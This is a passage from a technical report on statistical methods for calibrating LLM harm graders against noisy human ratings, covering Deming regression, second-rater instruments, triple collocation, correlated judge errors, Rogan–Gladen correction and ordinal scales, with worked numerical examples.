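This is the λ-free method that Manuilova tested. It is equivalent to dividing the ordinary regression slope, 0.533, by the reliability of the human rating, 0.667, so the result can be called the reliability-corrected slope. Item-specific error makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the grader's variance doesn't appear in the formula. If x is the average of r independent ratings, the evaluator should subtract Var(u)/r.

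The other way is to use the second human rating as an instrumental variable. Call the two ratings x₁ and x₂. If their errors are independent, they vary together only because of the true score, so their covariance is Var(T), or 4. The covariance of x₂ with the grader's score is βVar(T), or 3.2. The slope is

β = cov(x₂, y)/cov(x₂, x₁) = 3.2/4 = 0.8.

Sunkavalli's check with two humans works on the same principle. In the running example, assuming normal distributions, responses that one person rated 9 get an average of 7.67 from another person and 7.13 from the grader. Responses that the first person rated 1 get an average of 2.33 from the other person and 2.87 from the grader. From the lower group to the upper one, the second person's average rises by 5.33 points and the grader's rises by 4.27, which is 0.8 times as much.

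The slope is always relative to the scale of x₁, so the rater who supplies x₂ can use a different scale. A harsh x₂ rater who used only half the scale would halve both covariances and leave their ratio unchanged.

If both ratings are on the same scale, using one of them only as an instrument wastes information. The evaluator can instead average the two and divide the covariance of that average with y by cov(x₁, x₂). This gives exactly the same slope as the reliability correction for the averaged ratings if the evaluator estimates Var(u) from the differences between the two ratings. With 200 responses, each with two human ratings and one grade, the slope has a standard error of about 0.063, compared with about 0.056 for a Deming fit to the same data with exactly the right λ. The evaluator therefore loses little precision by avoiding λ.

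The evaluator can also use the new slope to estimate the error that repeated grading missed. The total variance of the grader's error is s_yy − βs_xy, or 4.06 − 2.56 = 1.5. Subtracting the replicate variance of 0.5 leaves 1.0 for the item-specific error. Estimates of this remainder can be negative by chance, and about half of them were in Manuilova's simulations without a matrix effect. A confidence interval entirely above zero is evidence of item-specific error. The evaluator still needs repeated grades for this subtraction and to judge how much averaging would help, but not to find the slope.

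### Correcting toward noisy human labels

*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) develops the second-rater method for market research, where researchers use language models to label features of advertisements, such as whether an ad tells a story, and then estimate how each feature relates to an outcome. They usually validate the labels on a small set that people have also labeled, but two people often disagree about whether an ad tells a story.

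Some correction methods adjust the results from the model's labels to match those from human labels. The paper shows that this target is wrong, because noise in the human ratings has already shrunk the human-label result by a factor equal to the ratings' reliability. In the running example, multiplying 0.8 by the same factor gives 0.533.

The researchers confirmed this in simulations and assembled 14,164 human annotations of 10,489 nationally aired television ads. For some features, especially those on which people disagreed most, the uncorrected results from the model's labels were closer to a reliability-adjusted estimate than the results from human labels were. Such cases were hard to identify with the standard validation measures, so an evaluator can't assume that the uncorrected results are better.

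In an earlier version of the paper, *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance*, Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025) stressed a different remedy, fine-tuning a model on the human annotations. The tuned model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other on many features, and its labels revealed effects that noise in the human labels had hidden. The researchers also counted it as a success that the model's results moved toward those from human labels. The later version explains why results from human labels can be a poor target.

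Its instrumental-variable method requires a second, independent rater for ads whose outcomes are known. The second rating must also be related to the outcome only through the feature itself. When the grader's score replaces the outcome, the second person's errors must therefore be unrelated to the grader's errors.

### When these slopes fail

Both slopes assume that the two people's errors are independent. If 0.5 of the human error variance of 2 comes from mistakes both people make, the covariance of their ratings is 4.5 instead of 4, and the slope falls to 0.71. If one person rates everything twice instead, and 1.5 of the error variance comes from that person's stable opinions, the slope falls further, to 0.58. Errors common to humans and the grader would also bias both slopes, because they add to the covariance between the human ratings and y.

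The responses must also differ enough in true harm. If Var(T) were 1 instead of 4, the standard error with 200 responses would rise from 0.063 to about 0.18, because the denominator would be small and uncertain. Having too few second ratings also reduces precision. If only 20 of the 200 responses had one, the uncertainty in Var(u) alone would give the reliability-corrected slope a standard error of about 0.13.

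Finally, the grader's errors must be unrelated to true harm. Apologies probably violate this assumption, because models often apologize when they refuse a harmful request. Suppose the 30% of responses with an apology average 2 points less harmful than the rest, and the grader again takes off 2 points for each apology. Both methods would then give a slope of 1.01, which correctly describes how the grader's scores rise with harm in this set of responses. But if a safety fix made responses less harmful without adding apologies, the grader's score would fall by only 0.8 points for each point of true harm.

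## When graders and humans share biases

Suppose the item-specific errors in the running example come from alarming wording, which raises the grader's score even when the content is harmless. Now suppose the same wording raises every human's rating by as much as it raises the grader's score. The wording effect still has a variance of 1.0 and no relation to true harm. The variance of the human ratings rises from 6 to 7, the variance of the grader's scores stays at 4.06, and the covariance rises from 3.2 to 4.2.

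An evaluator who collects two grades and two people's ratings for each response would see no sign of the shared bias. The repeats give error variances of 2 and 0.5, so λ is 0.25 and Deming regression gives a slope of 0.846. The second-rater method, which needs no λ, gives 4.2/5, or 0.84. Both are close to the true slope of 0.8. The corrected correlation between the two scores is 0.995 because the grader and the humans are rating nearly the same mixture of harm and alarm. But the grader's stable score, the average of unlimited regradings, correlates with true harm at only 0.848.

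The calibration can mislead when the mixture of true harm and wording effect changes. Suppose a developer trains a model to sound calmer, which removes 1 point of the wording effect but leaves the content just as dangerous. The grader's average falls by 1 point, so the evaluator divides by 0.84 and infers that true harm fell by 1.19 points. Human ratings would seem to confirm the improvement, because their average also falls by 1 point.

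The estimated slope stays fairly close to the true one because the second-rater estimate is a weighted average of two slopes. The grader moves 0.8 points per point of true harm and 1 point per point of the humans' wording effect, and the weights are the variances, 4 and 1. If the wording moved the grader three times as much as it moved people, the estimated slope would be 1.24 and the corrected correlation would drop to 0.82, which the evaluator could at least take as a warning. A shared bias is hardest to notice when it moves the grader and the humans in about the same proportion as real harm does.

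### Why more ratings don't help

Averaging over more people shrinks their individual errors but not the wording effect, which they all share. The average approaches the human consensus H, which is the true score plus the wording effect. The data then look exactly like those from a study in which H is the true score, with a variance of 5, and the grader has a slope of 0.84. With normal distributions, researchers could not tell the two situations apart, however many ratings or regradings they collected.

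The check for errors that repeated grading does not detect also fails. The grader's total error variance appears to be 4.06 − 0.84 × 4.2, or 0.532. Subtracting the replicate variance of 0.5 leaves 0.032, although the item-specific variance is really 1.0. With one grade and two human ratings per response, an evaluator would need more than 15,000 responses to distinguish 0.032 from zero, and would still take it for a small error peculiar to the grader.

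### Deming regression with correlated errors

If the evaluator knows how strongly the errors are related, a more general version of Deming regression can allow for it. Let E be the variance of the human's total error, including the shared part. The grader's total error variance is λE, and the covariance between the two errors is cE. The data then satisfy three equations:

s_xx = Var(T) + E

s_xy = βVar(T) + cE

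s_yy = β²Var(T) + λE

Eliminating Var(T) and E gives

β²(s_xy − c·s_xx) + β(λs_xx − s_yy) + (c·s_yy − λs_xy) = 0.

When c = 0, this is the ordinary Deming equation. The fit minimizes the same sum of squared gaps as before, now divided by λ − 2cβ + β² instead of λ + β².

In the example, the total error variances are 3 and 1.5 and the covariance is 1, so λ is 0.5 and c is 1/3. The equation becomes 1.867β² − 0.56β − 0.747 = 0, with roots 0.8 and −0.5. The second root implies a negative variance for true harm, so the slope is 0.8. The R package *bfsl*, available on CRAN, fits lines of this kind with York regression, which includes Deming regression as a special case. In this example, the inputs for each response would be error standard deviations of 1.73 for the human and 1.22 for the grader, and an error correlation of 0.47.

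The correction can make the slope estimate less accurate if the evaluator takes λ from repeated scores, which give 0.25 when the ratio of total error variances is 0.5. Combining λ = 0.25 with the correct c of 1/3 gives a slope of 1.09, which is much worse than the slope from ignoring the shared error.

Since an evaluator can't estimate c from the ratings, they can report results for a range of values. It is easier to assume a shared variance h and calculate c and λ from it. If the bias shifts the grader's and the humans' ratings by the same number of points, then Var(T) is 5 − h, the slope β is (4.2 − h)/(5 − h), and c is h/(2 + h). The grader's total error variance is 4.06 − β²Var(T), and dividing it by 2 + h gives λ.

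| Assumed shared variance | c | λ | Slope | Inferred fall in true harm | Correlation of grader's stable score with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 1.90 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.95 | 0.92 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 2.18 | 0.67 |

The fifth column is for a safety fix that lowers the grader's average by 1.6 points without changing the wording. The last row doesn't quite fit the data, because it requires a grader error variance of at least 2.5 but leaves only 2.45. With 200 responses, a gap that small would be within sampling error.

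The slope changes little over this range, but the correlation with true harm changes a lot, so an evaluator could report the slope with some confidence while acknowledging that the grader might track harm only moderately well. The range should also include cases where the wording moves the grader and the humans by different amounts. With a shared variance of 1 on the human side, the slope would be 0.85 if the wording moved the grader by 0.8 points for every point it moved the humans, and 0.75 if it moved the grader by 1.2.

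### Adding a third measurer

With three measurements of each response, it seems possible to solve for all the errors without repeating anything. F. E. Grubbs published a method of this kind in 1948. O'Bryon (1977), in *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability*, describes it for US Army tests, where several instruments measure the same event and nobody can repeat the event if the test destroys the object. Subtracting one instrument's reading from another's cancels the true value and leaves only the errors. With three instruments, the error variance of the first is

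s₁₁ + s₂₃ − s₁₂ − s₁₃,

where s₁₁ is the variance of its readings and the other terms are the covariances between pairs of instruments.

Grubbs's method assumes independent errors and a common scale. A grader with a slope of 0.8 violates the second assumption. If we added a second grader with the same slope and independent errors to the original running example, the method would estimate the human error variance as 2.16 instead of its true value of 2.

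Triple collocation, a method from earth science, allows the scales to differ. For a human x and two graders, y₁ and y₂, it gives

β₁ = Cov(y₁, y₂)/Cov(x, y₂)

Var(u) = Var(x) − Cov(x, y₁)Cov(x, y₂)/Cov(y₁, y₂)

Var(v₁) = Var(y₁) − Cov(x, y₁)Cov(y₁, y₂)/Cov(x, y₂).

These formulas are correct if all three errors are independent. Suppose instead that alarming wording misleads graders but not people, and that the true error variances are 2 for the human and 1.5 for the grader. If the second grader is identical to the first, wording affects both in the same way, and their covariance is 2.56 + 1, or 3.56. The method then gives a grader error variance of 0.5, a human error variance of 3.12 and a slope of 1.11. It treats the graders' shared error as real variation in harm, and it attributes the absence of that variation from the human ratings to human error.

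Soil scientists have found the same problem. *Evaluation of Assumptions in Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis* (2014) compared two kinds of satellite estimate and a computer model with dense ground measurements at four sites. Triple collocation generally underestimated the random error of the satellite and model estimates because the errors were correlated.

McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues showed in *Extended triple collocation* (2014) that the same three measurements also give each instrument's correlation with the unknown truth, with no further assumptions. Shared error distorts these correlations too. In the example with two identical graders, the estimated correlation with true harm is 0.94 for a single grade and 0.69 for a single human rating. The true values are 0.79 and 0.82, so the method would wrongly rank the grader above the human.

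*Triple Collocation Analysis for Two Error-Correlated Datasets* (González-Gambau, Turiel and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to two instruments with correlated errors and a third with independent errors. This resembles having two graders and a human. In the paper's simulations, though, the estimates were worst when the independent instrument was the noisiest, as the human is in the running example. With few observations, the bias in an estimated error reached 30% of the largest error's standard deviation. The method also requires the instruments' relative scales to be known, unlike calibration. If the slopes are unknown, three measurers give only six variances and covariances for estimating seven unknowns.

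If two people have rated some of the responses, their ratings can provide a check on the result. Their disagreement gives an error variance of 2, not the 3.12 from triple collocation. Replacing the second grader with the second person turns triple collocation into the second-rater method and brings the slope back to 0.8.

### How much do graders' errors overlap?

In the example where a bias affects only the graders, the triple-collocation slope is 0.8 + 0.47ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two graders' total errors. A moderate ρ can therefore bring the slope close to 1 and make a compressed scale look normal.

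In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured such correlations for nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for repeated verdicts, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 2.6.

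All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Item difficulty explained little of this overlap. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation between judges' errors fell to 0.06. Choosing models from different companies didn't reduce the overlap much, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

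Newer and more accurate models can make even more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the general benchmark RewardBench, the three averaged 92% accuracy and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they averaged 71% and the correlation was 0.60 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.68). The three judges were equivalent to 1.37 independent ones on the safety data, and their majority vote was right slightly less often than the average judge.

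If two graders' scores had errors this closely related, triple collocation would give a slope of 1.08 in the running example. Pairing a frontier model with a weaker one might reduce the problem. Frontier and open-weight judges had an error correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench, and Hossain and colleagues' averages imply about 0.16 on the safety data. A correlation of 0.16 would give a slope of 0.88.

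All these correlations are based on errors measured against reference labels, so a wrong label makes every judge who answers correctly look wrong at the same time. If three judges each erred independently on 9% of pairs and 24% of the labels were wrong, the judges would have 71% accuracy against the labels and an error correlation of 0.60, exactly as on the safety data. But their majority vote would match the labels about 75% of the time, and the actual figure was 68%, so label errors are unlikely to fully explain the correlation.

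Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels, which raised the average correlation among ten open-weight judges only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, and label errors inflate the correlation much more for accurate judges. The researchers also warn that systematic label errors could distort the estimate.

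Scores have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. Any error in the human rating would shift all the differences by the same amount. In the original running example, where all the errors are unrelated, the differences for two graders would still have a correlation of 0.81. The study's other two datasets provide better evidence that models share errors, because they consist of multiple-choice questions with answer keys.

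Using items with known answers avoids this difficulty. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models judged whether images were real or synthetic. Across 999 images, correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models and at 0.26 to 0.34 between the humans and a model. These correlations partly reflect some images being harder than others, and they come from image judgments, so they are weak evidence for the size of the overlap in harm scores. They suggest, however, that a second model is a poor choice of independent measurer.

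LLM graders can agree well with people and still make the same errors as each other. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), LLM judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Yet two judges both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers.

Kohli estimates that ten people's labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as the nine models' verdicts are worth. But the same pool of people defines the correct answers, so this comparison can't measure biases that people share. If most of them make the same mistake, that mistake counts as the correct answer, and a model that avoids it gets marked wrong.

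### Evidence of biases that people and graders share

A direct test has people and graders judge the same responses while only the suspected feature changes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model exaggerate one feature at a time and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. They then compared the human majority with three LLM evaluators and four reward models (models trained to predict human preferences).

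List formatting was the clearest shared preference. The reward models chose the version with a list about as often as people did, and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs. This preference could be reasonable, since a list may be easier to use. On a harm scale, numbered instructions might be more dangerous than the same instructions in a long paragraph.

The LLM evaluators and people mostly differed on the other features, including length and vagueness. The evaluators chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Across all five features, the evaluators' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. If harm ratings followed the same pattern, most of these biases would count as item-specific errors of the grader, which the second-rater method can handle.

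That conclusion may be too optimistic. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature can make people notice it more. A flattering tone might therefore influence them more in everyday ratings than in the experiment. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference.

The evidence on length is also mixed. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, always choosing the longer response matches about 57% of human choices in two datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of that preference may be justified, because longer responses often contain more useful information. The same review cites studies in which LLM judges' preference for long responses differed from people's.

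Some shared preferences are for specific phrases. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) examined phrases that contrast one thing with another. When people chose between two responses, they favored "rather than" at least as much as LLM judges did, and all four reward models tested scored a sentence higher with such a clause than without it. The effects were modest. The comparison of people's choices controlled only for length, so the responses may have differed in other ways.

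Most of the evidence on how a confident tone biases raters concerns only humans. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive responses. They also marked more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that a confident tone lowered users' odds of detecting faulty reasoning by about 39%, without changing their reported trust.

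Studies of LLM graders have found related weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses controlled changes to test for authority bias, a preference for answers that include citations, whether or not they are correct. Crowdworkers' trust in an assertive tone and graders' preference for citations may have similar causes, but finding each bias separately doesn't show that the two affect the same responses by similar amounts.

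The evidence that people and graders share a preference is therefore fairly good for list formatting, weak for length and particular phrases, and indirect for confidence. These studies mostly measured preferences or the detection of mistakes. None had people and graders rate the harmfulness of the same edited responses, so they can't be used to estimate c for a harm scale.

### Designs that could expose a shared bias

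An evaluator who suspects that a particular feature biases scores can measure its effect with controlled edits. To test alarming wording, the evaluator could take 100 calm responses and write an alarming version of each without changing the content. Different people should rate the two versions so that nobody can guess the purpose. Suppose half of the calibration responses are alarming and the wording adds 2 points to both their human ratings and their grades, which produces the variance of 1.0 in the running example. If the edits have the same effect on every response, the average difference between versions would estimate those 2 points with a standard error of 0.2 for single human ratings and 0.1 for single grades.

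The evaluator can then subtract the estimated effects from the scores of the alarming responses in the calibration set. The variances return to 6 and 3.06 and the covariance to 3.2, so Deming regression with λ = 0.25 gives a slope of 0.8 again. This works even if alarming responses tend to be more harmful. In that case, subtracting 1.0 from the covariance would fail, because the covariance would also reflect the relation between wording and harm.

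The edits need checking because changing the tone can also change the advice. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) pairs edits that leave a paper's soundness unchanged with edits that damage its reasoning. People who checked a sample judged 88% of the changes to the research logic correct. A harm study could pair a change of tone with the removal of an essential step from dangerous instructions. If neither edit changed a grader's score, the unchanged score after the tone edit would not be evidence of good judgment.

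Some responses are written so that their true score is known. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) includes responses that promise a step-by-step guide to something harmful and then stop. One grader gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, despite explicit instructions in its prompt to treat such responses as harmless. An evaluator could mix a few of these into the human rating task to see whether people also score them as harmful and so share the error, or score them near zero, which would mean the error is only the grader's.

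Edits test only the features that the evaluator thinks of. A criterion that doesn't depend on wording can reveal bias from other features. For example, an expert could check whether each step in a response is correct, or a safe practical test could measure whether people who follow the response succeed at a comparable harmless task. Using such a criterion, w, as an instrumental variable gives the correct slope of 0.8. With 200 responses and a w in which half the variance is error, the standard error is about 0.07. That is larger than the gap between 0.84 and 0.80, so comparing the two slopes would not reveal the shared bias.

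Two independent criteria, w₁ and w₂, can reveal it. The variance of true harm is

Cov(x, w₁)Cov(x, w₂)/Cov(w₁, w₂),

which is 4 in the example. The covariance between two people's ratings is 5, and the difference of 1 is the variance of the error that people share. This is triple collocation with measurers that have different weaknesses. It also shows how much error the grader and the humans have in common, because the covariance of 4.2 exceeds βVar(T) by 1. The estimate of the shared human variance is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.46 for 200 responses if each criterion is half error.

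Experts may also respond to tone, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. If alarming wording shifted the expert criterion half as much as it shifted ordinary raters' scores, the estimated shared variance would fall from 1.0 to 0.5.

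## Pass or fail labels and short rating scales in safety evaluation

In many safety evaluations, raters only judge whether a response is harmful. Let T, x and y each be 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". The basic model x = T + u then fails because the human's error u depends on the truth T. The error can only be 0 or −1 for a harmful response, and 0 or +1 for a harmless one.

Suppose 20% of responses are harmful. People flag 90% of the harmful responses and pass 95% of the harmless ones, so the human error u averages −0.10 for harmful responses and +0.05 for harmless ones. The average human label therefore differs by 0.85 between the two groups, instead of 1. The grader flags 85% of the harmful responses and passes 90% of the harmless ones, a difference of 0.75. The human and grader errors are also correlated across the whole set, because neither can be positive on a harmful response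 or negative on a harmless one. This happens even if the mistakes are independent given the truth, meaning that within each group, a human mistake on a response doesn't change the chance of a grader mistake on it.

If repeated labels capture all the random error, λ is 0.0975/0.056, or 1.74, and Deming regression still gives a slope of 0.88. This slope equals 0.75/0.85 and relates the grader's scores to the human labels, not to true harm. λ also depends on the mix of responses, ranging from 1.42 if all are harmful to 1.89 if none are.

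### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

A misclassification model describes a rater by two probabilities. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful responses that the rater flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless responses that the rater passes. If π is the share of responses that are truly harmful, the grader flags a share

p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)π.

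Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM graders. In the example, the grader flags 25% of responses, so the formula gives a corrected rate of (0.25 − 0.10)/0.75, or 20%.

This grader's raw rate is too high when fewer than 40% of responses are harmful and too low when more are. At 40%, its false positives and false negatives cancel out. The raw rate also understates improvements. If a safety fix cuts the true share of harmful responses from 20% to 10%, the raw rate falls by only 7.5 percentage points.

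Evaluators have to estimate Se and Sp from human labels. If the mistakes are independent given the truth, 1,000 responses would divide like this:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human flags | 157 | 63 | 220 |
| Human passes | 93 | 687 | 780 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Against the human labels, the grader appears to have a sensitivity of 157/220, or 0.714, and a specificity of 687/780, or 0.881. Both are lower than the true values. For example, the human raters flagged 40 harmless responses, and the 36 that the grader correctly passed count as errors.

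With these apparent values, the corrected rate is (0.25 + 0.881 − 1)/(0.714 + 0.881 − 1), or 22%, which is the share that people flagged rather than the true 20%. If the calibration set is representative, the correction always returns the human labelling rate, whatever errors people make. Lee and colleagues treat the human label as the truth and assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements.

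### Correcting for human errors too

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026) extends the method to imperfect human labels. If the human error rates are known, the same formula corrects the human labelling rate from 22% to (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20%.

The grader's true error rates follow from the table. Let a be the share of all responses that are harmful and flagged by the grader, and b the share that are harmless and flagged by the grader. Then

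0.157 = 0.90a + 0.05b

0.093 = 0.10a + 0.95b.

The solution is a = 0.17 and b = 0.08. Dividing a by the 20% of responses that are harmful gives the grader's sensitivity, 0.85, and dividing b by the 80% that are harmless gives its false-positive rate, 0.10. This step requires the human's and the grader's mistakes to be independent given the true label.

The human error rates have to come from adjudicated examples, for which a more reliable process has settled the answer. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, uncertainty about those rates alone gives the corrected share of harmful responses a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, however many ordinary labels the evaluator collects. Without any information about the error rates, one human label per response cannot determine the true share. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a labelling rate of 22% is compatible with a true share of 24% if people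 never flag harmless responses, and with 15% if they flag a tenth of them.

A second human label can help because, if both people have the same error rates, two human labels and a grader's label supply five independent frequencies for five unknowns: the share of harmful responses and the sensitivity and specificity of the humans and of the grader. This also assumes that errors in the three labels are independent given the true label, which fails if almost everyone misses certain harmful responses. And if people disagree because they define harm differently, sensitivity has no meaning until the evaluator chooses a definition.

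### Correcting the grader or predicting the human label

Prediction-powered inference treats the grader's label as a prediction of the human label. It adds the average human-minus-grader difference in the calibration set to the grader's rate on the large set. In the example, this gives 25% + (22% − 25%) = 22%. Chen and colleagues compare this method and a tuned version with the Rogan–Gladen correction. The tuned version starts with the human rate on the calibration set and adds a weight times the difference between the grader's rates on the two sets (large minus calibration). The best weight is slightly below the slope from regressing human labels on the grader's labels.

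The table assumes 10,000 graded responses and a separate random sample of 200 with both LLM grades and human labels. The last column applies the same calibration to a safer model, where only 5% of responses are harmful. People would flag 9.3% of that model's responses.

| Method | Estimate when 20% are harmful | Standard error (points) | Estimate when 5% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw rate | 25% | 0.4 | 13.8% |
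| The 200 human labels alone | 22% | 2.9 | 22% |
| Rogan–Gladen, apparent error rates | 22% | 4.3 | 3.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 22% | 2.8 | 10.8% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 22% | 2.4 | 16.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen, true error rates known | 20% | 0.6 | 5.0% |

When the calibration set is a random sample of the evaluation set, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples its variance is never higher than that of Rogan–Gladen with estimated error rates. They also tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' responses. Each pair had 414 to 494 comparisons, and they treated 10% of the human choices as known. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate, which can only be between 0 and 1, had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen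 and 0.27 to 0.30 with tuned prediction-powered inference. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide because the method divides by Se + Sp − 1, which was only 0.14 to 0.46 for these graders. Rogan–Gladen isn't always this imprecise, since Lee and colleagues got 95% intervals 0.18 to 0.27 wide with it on other Chatbot Arena comparisons.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimate because it can handle a change in the share of positive cases. In their simulation, half the test cases were positive while the share in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%, and only this estimate remained unbiased. The choice between ordinary regression and the grader's true line involves the same trade-off, because the prediction depends on the population while the grader's error rates may not.

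But that advantage depends on error-free human labels. If people labelled the safer model's responses, more than half of their flags would be false alarms, and the grader's apparent sensitivity would fall from 0.714 to 0.465, even though neither the grader nor the people had changed. That is why correcting with the old apparent rates gives 3.1%, below both the true share and the share people would flag. An evaluator comparing models with very different harm rates therefore needs either new human labels for each model or good estimates of the human error rates.

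Even an accurate grader may not save any human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Calibrating the checker took fewer human labels than estimating accuracy directly from human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as the direct estimate. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a checker that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. Similarly, a grader that passed every response in the harm example would be 80% accurate.

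### Ratings from 1 to 5

Short rating scales have milder versions of the same problem. A response that deserves a 5 can't get a 6, so any error in its score is downward. Suppose people perceive harm with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, then round to the nearest score from 1 to 5. Responses that deserve a 5 get 4.62 on average, and those that deserve a 1 get 1.38. The error variance is 1.02 for responses that deserve a 3 but only 0.40 for those that deserve a 1 or a 5. Averaging more raters doesn't remove the bias, because the average for a response that deserves a 5 approaches 4.62.

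Now suppose a grader uses exactly the same harm scale as the human raters but with half the error, so its average ratings at the two ends are 4.84 and 1.16. If the five true scores are equally common, Deming regression with the λ from independent repeats gives a slope of 1.12. The slope is above 1 only because the limits of the scale compress the noisier human ratings more, not because the grader stretches the human scale by 12%.

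Rounding also creates ties and, like a temperature of zero, can make errors undetectable in repeated ratings. A rater who perceives a harm of 4.4 with little error will give a 4 every time, but one who perceives 4.5 will sometimes give a 4 and sometimes a 5. The within-response variance therefore depends partly on how close the responses are to a rounding boundary.

A Deming line can still reveal a large difference in scale. A slope of 0.5 with a well-supported λ would be hard to explain by the limits in this example. The line can also convert average scores approximately if most responses are away from the ends of the scale and a plot shows no clear curve. It poorly estimates the share of responses that deserve at least a 4, because that share depends on the individual steps of the scale.

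The steps may also be uneven. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, point out that moving from 5 to 6 on a ten-point scale might cross an important threshold, while moving from 9 to 10 might be a small improvement. Their solution is ordered logistic regression, which places each response on a continuous hidden scale and estimates the cutpoints between scores. If φ is the response's position and c_j is the cutpoint above score j, then

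log[P(score ≤ j)/P(score > j)] = c_j − φ.

On a five-point scale, a response at the top cutpoint has a 50% chance of getting a 5. Shifting the grader's scores up by one unit on the hidden scale raises that chance to 73%. For a response three units above the cutpoint, the same shift raises the chance only from 95% to 98%.

Dubois and colleagues build φ by adding effects for the grader, the model that wrote the response, and the item. Extra terms can show whether a grader favors a particular model or treats certain items differently. In the hierarchical version, each grader's severity comes from a distribution for its group, human or LLM, so the estimate for a grader with few scores also uses information from the others in its group. In one simulated example, a standard measure of agreement between graders was below zero but rose substantially once differences in severity were removed, because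 the graders mostly agreed on how the items compared and disagreed about how high to score. All the examples use simulated data, so they show how to use the method rather than how real graders behave.

The comparison treats human scores as "a form of ground truth". If every human rater scores too high, the difference will appear in the model as severity in the LLM graders. The main equations also give all graders the same cutpoints and let them differ only by a shift, so only the extra terms could capture compression.

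*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an ordinal version of a calibration line. Its model gives humans and the grader separate cutpoints, and makes the grader's hidden score a straight-line function of the human one plus the effects of named features such as length. The model allows for random variation in each human label, but it targets human preference, so it would preserve any bias that people and the grader share. It also leaves out item-specific errors that the named features don't explain. Because the fit predicts human labels from the grader's hidden scores, these errors would make the grader's slope look too steep, as happens when an evaluator regresses x on y and then inverts the line.

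Another option is to estimate a table of how often the grader gives each score to responses with each human score, then invert it. This extends Rogan–Gladen to several categories. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 paper reviews with six possible verdicts and 200 labelled examples. The true number of "weak accept" verdicts was 250. The grader gave 312 on average, and the correction reduced this to 265. But the standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8, because a six-category table has 30 probabilities to estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or restricting the possible errors.

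Quantile matching, the distribution-matching method that Subasic and colleagues tested, fits the grader's scores to the observed human ratings, including their noise, without estimating error rates. It also can't separate tied scores, so if the grader gives 40% of responses a 5 and people give only 15% a 5, every grader 5 remains a 5. For pass or fail decisions based on a finer score, quantile matching amounts to choosing the threshold at which the grader flags the same share of responses as people do, which is 22% in the example.

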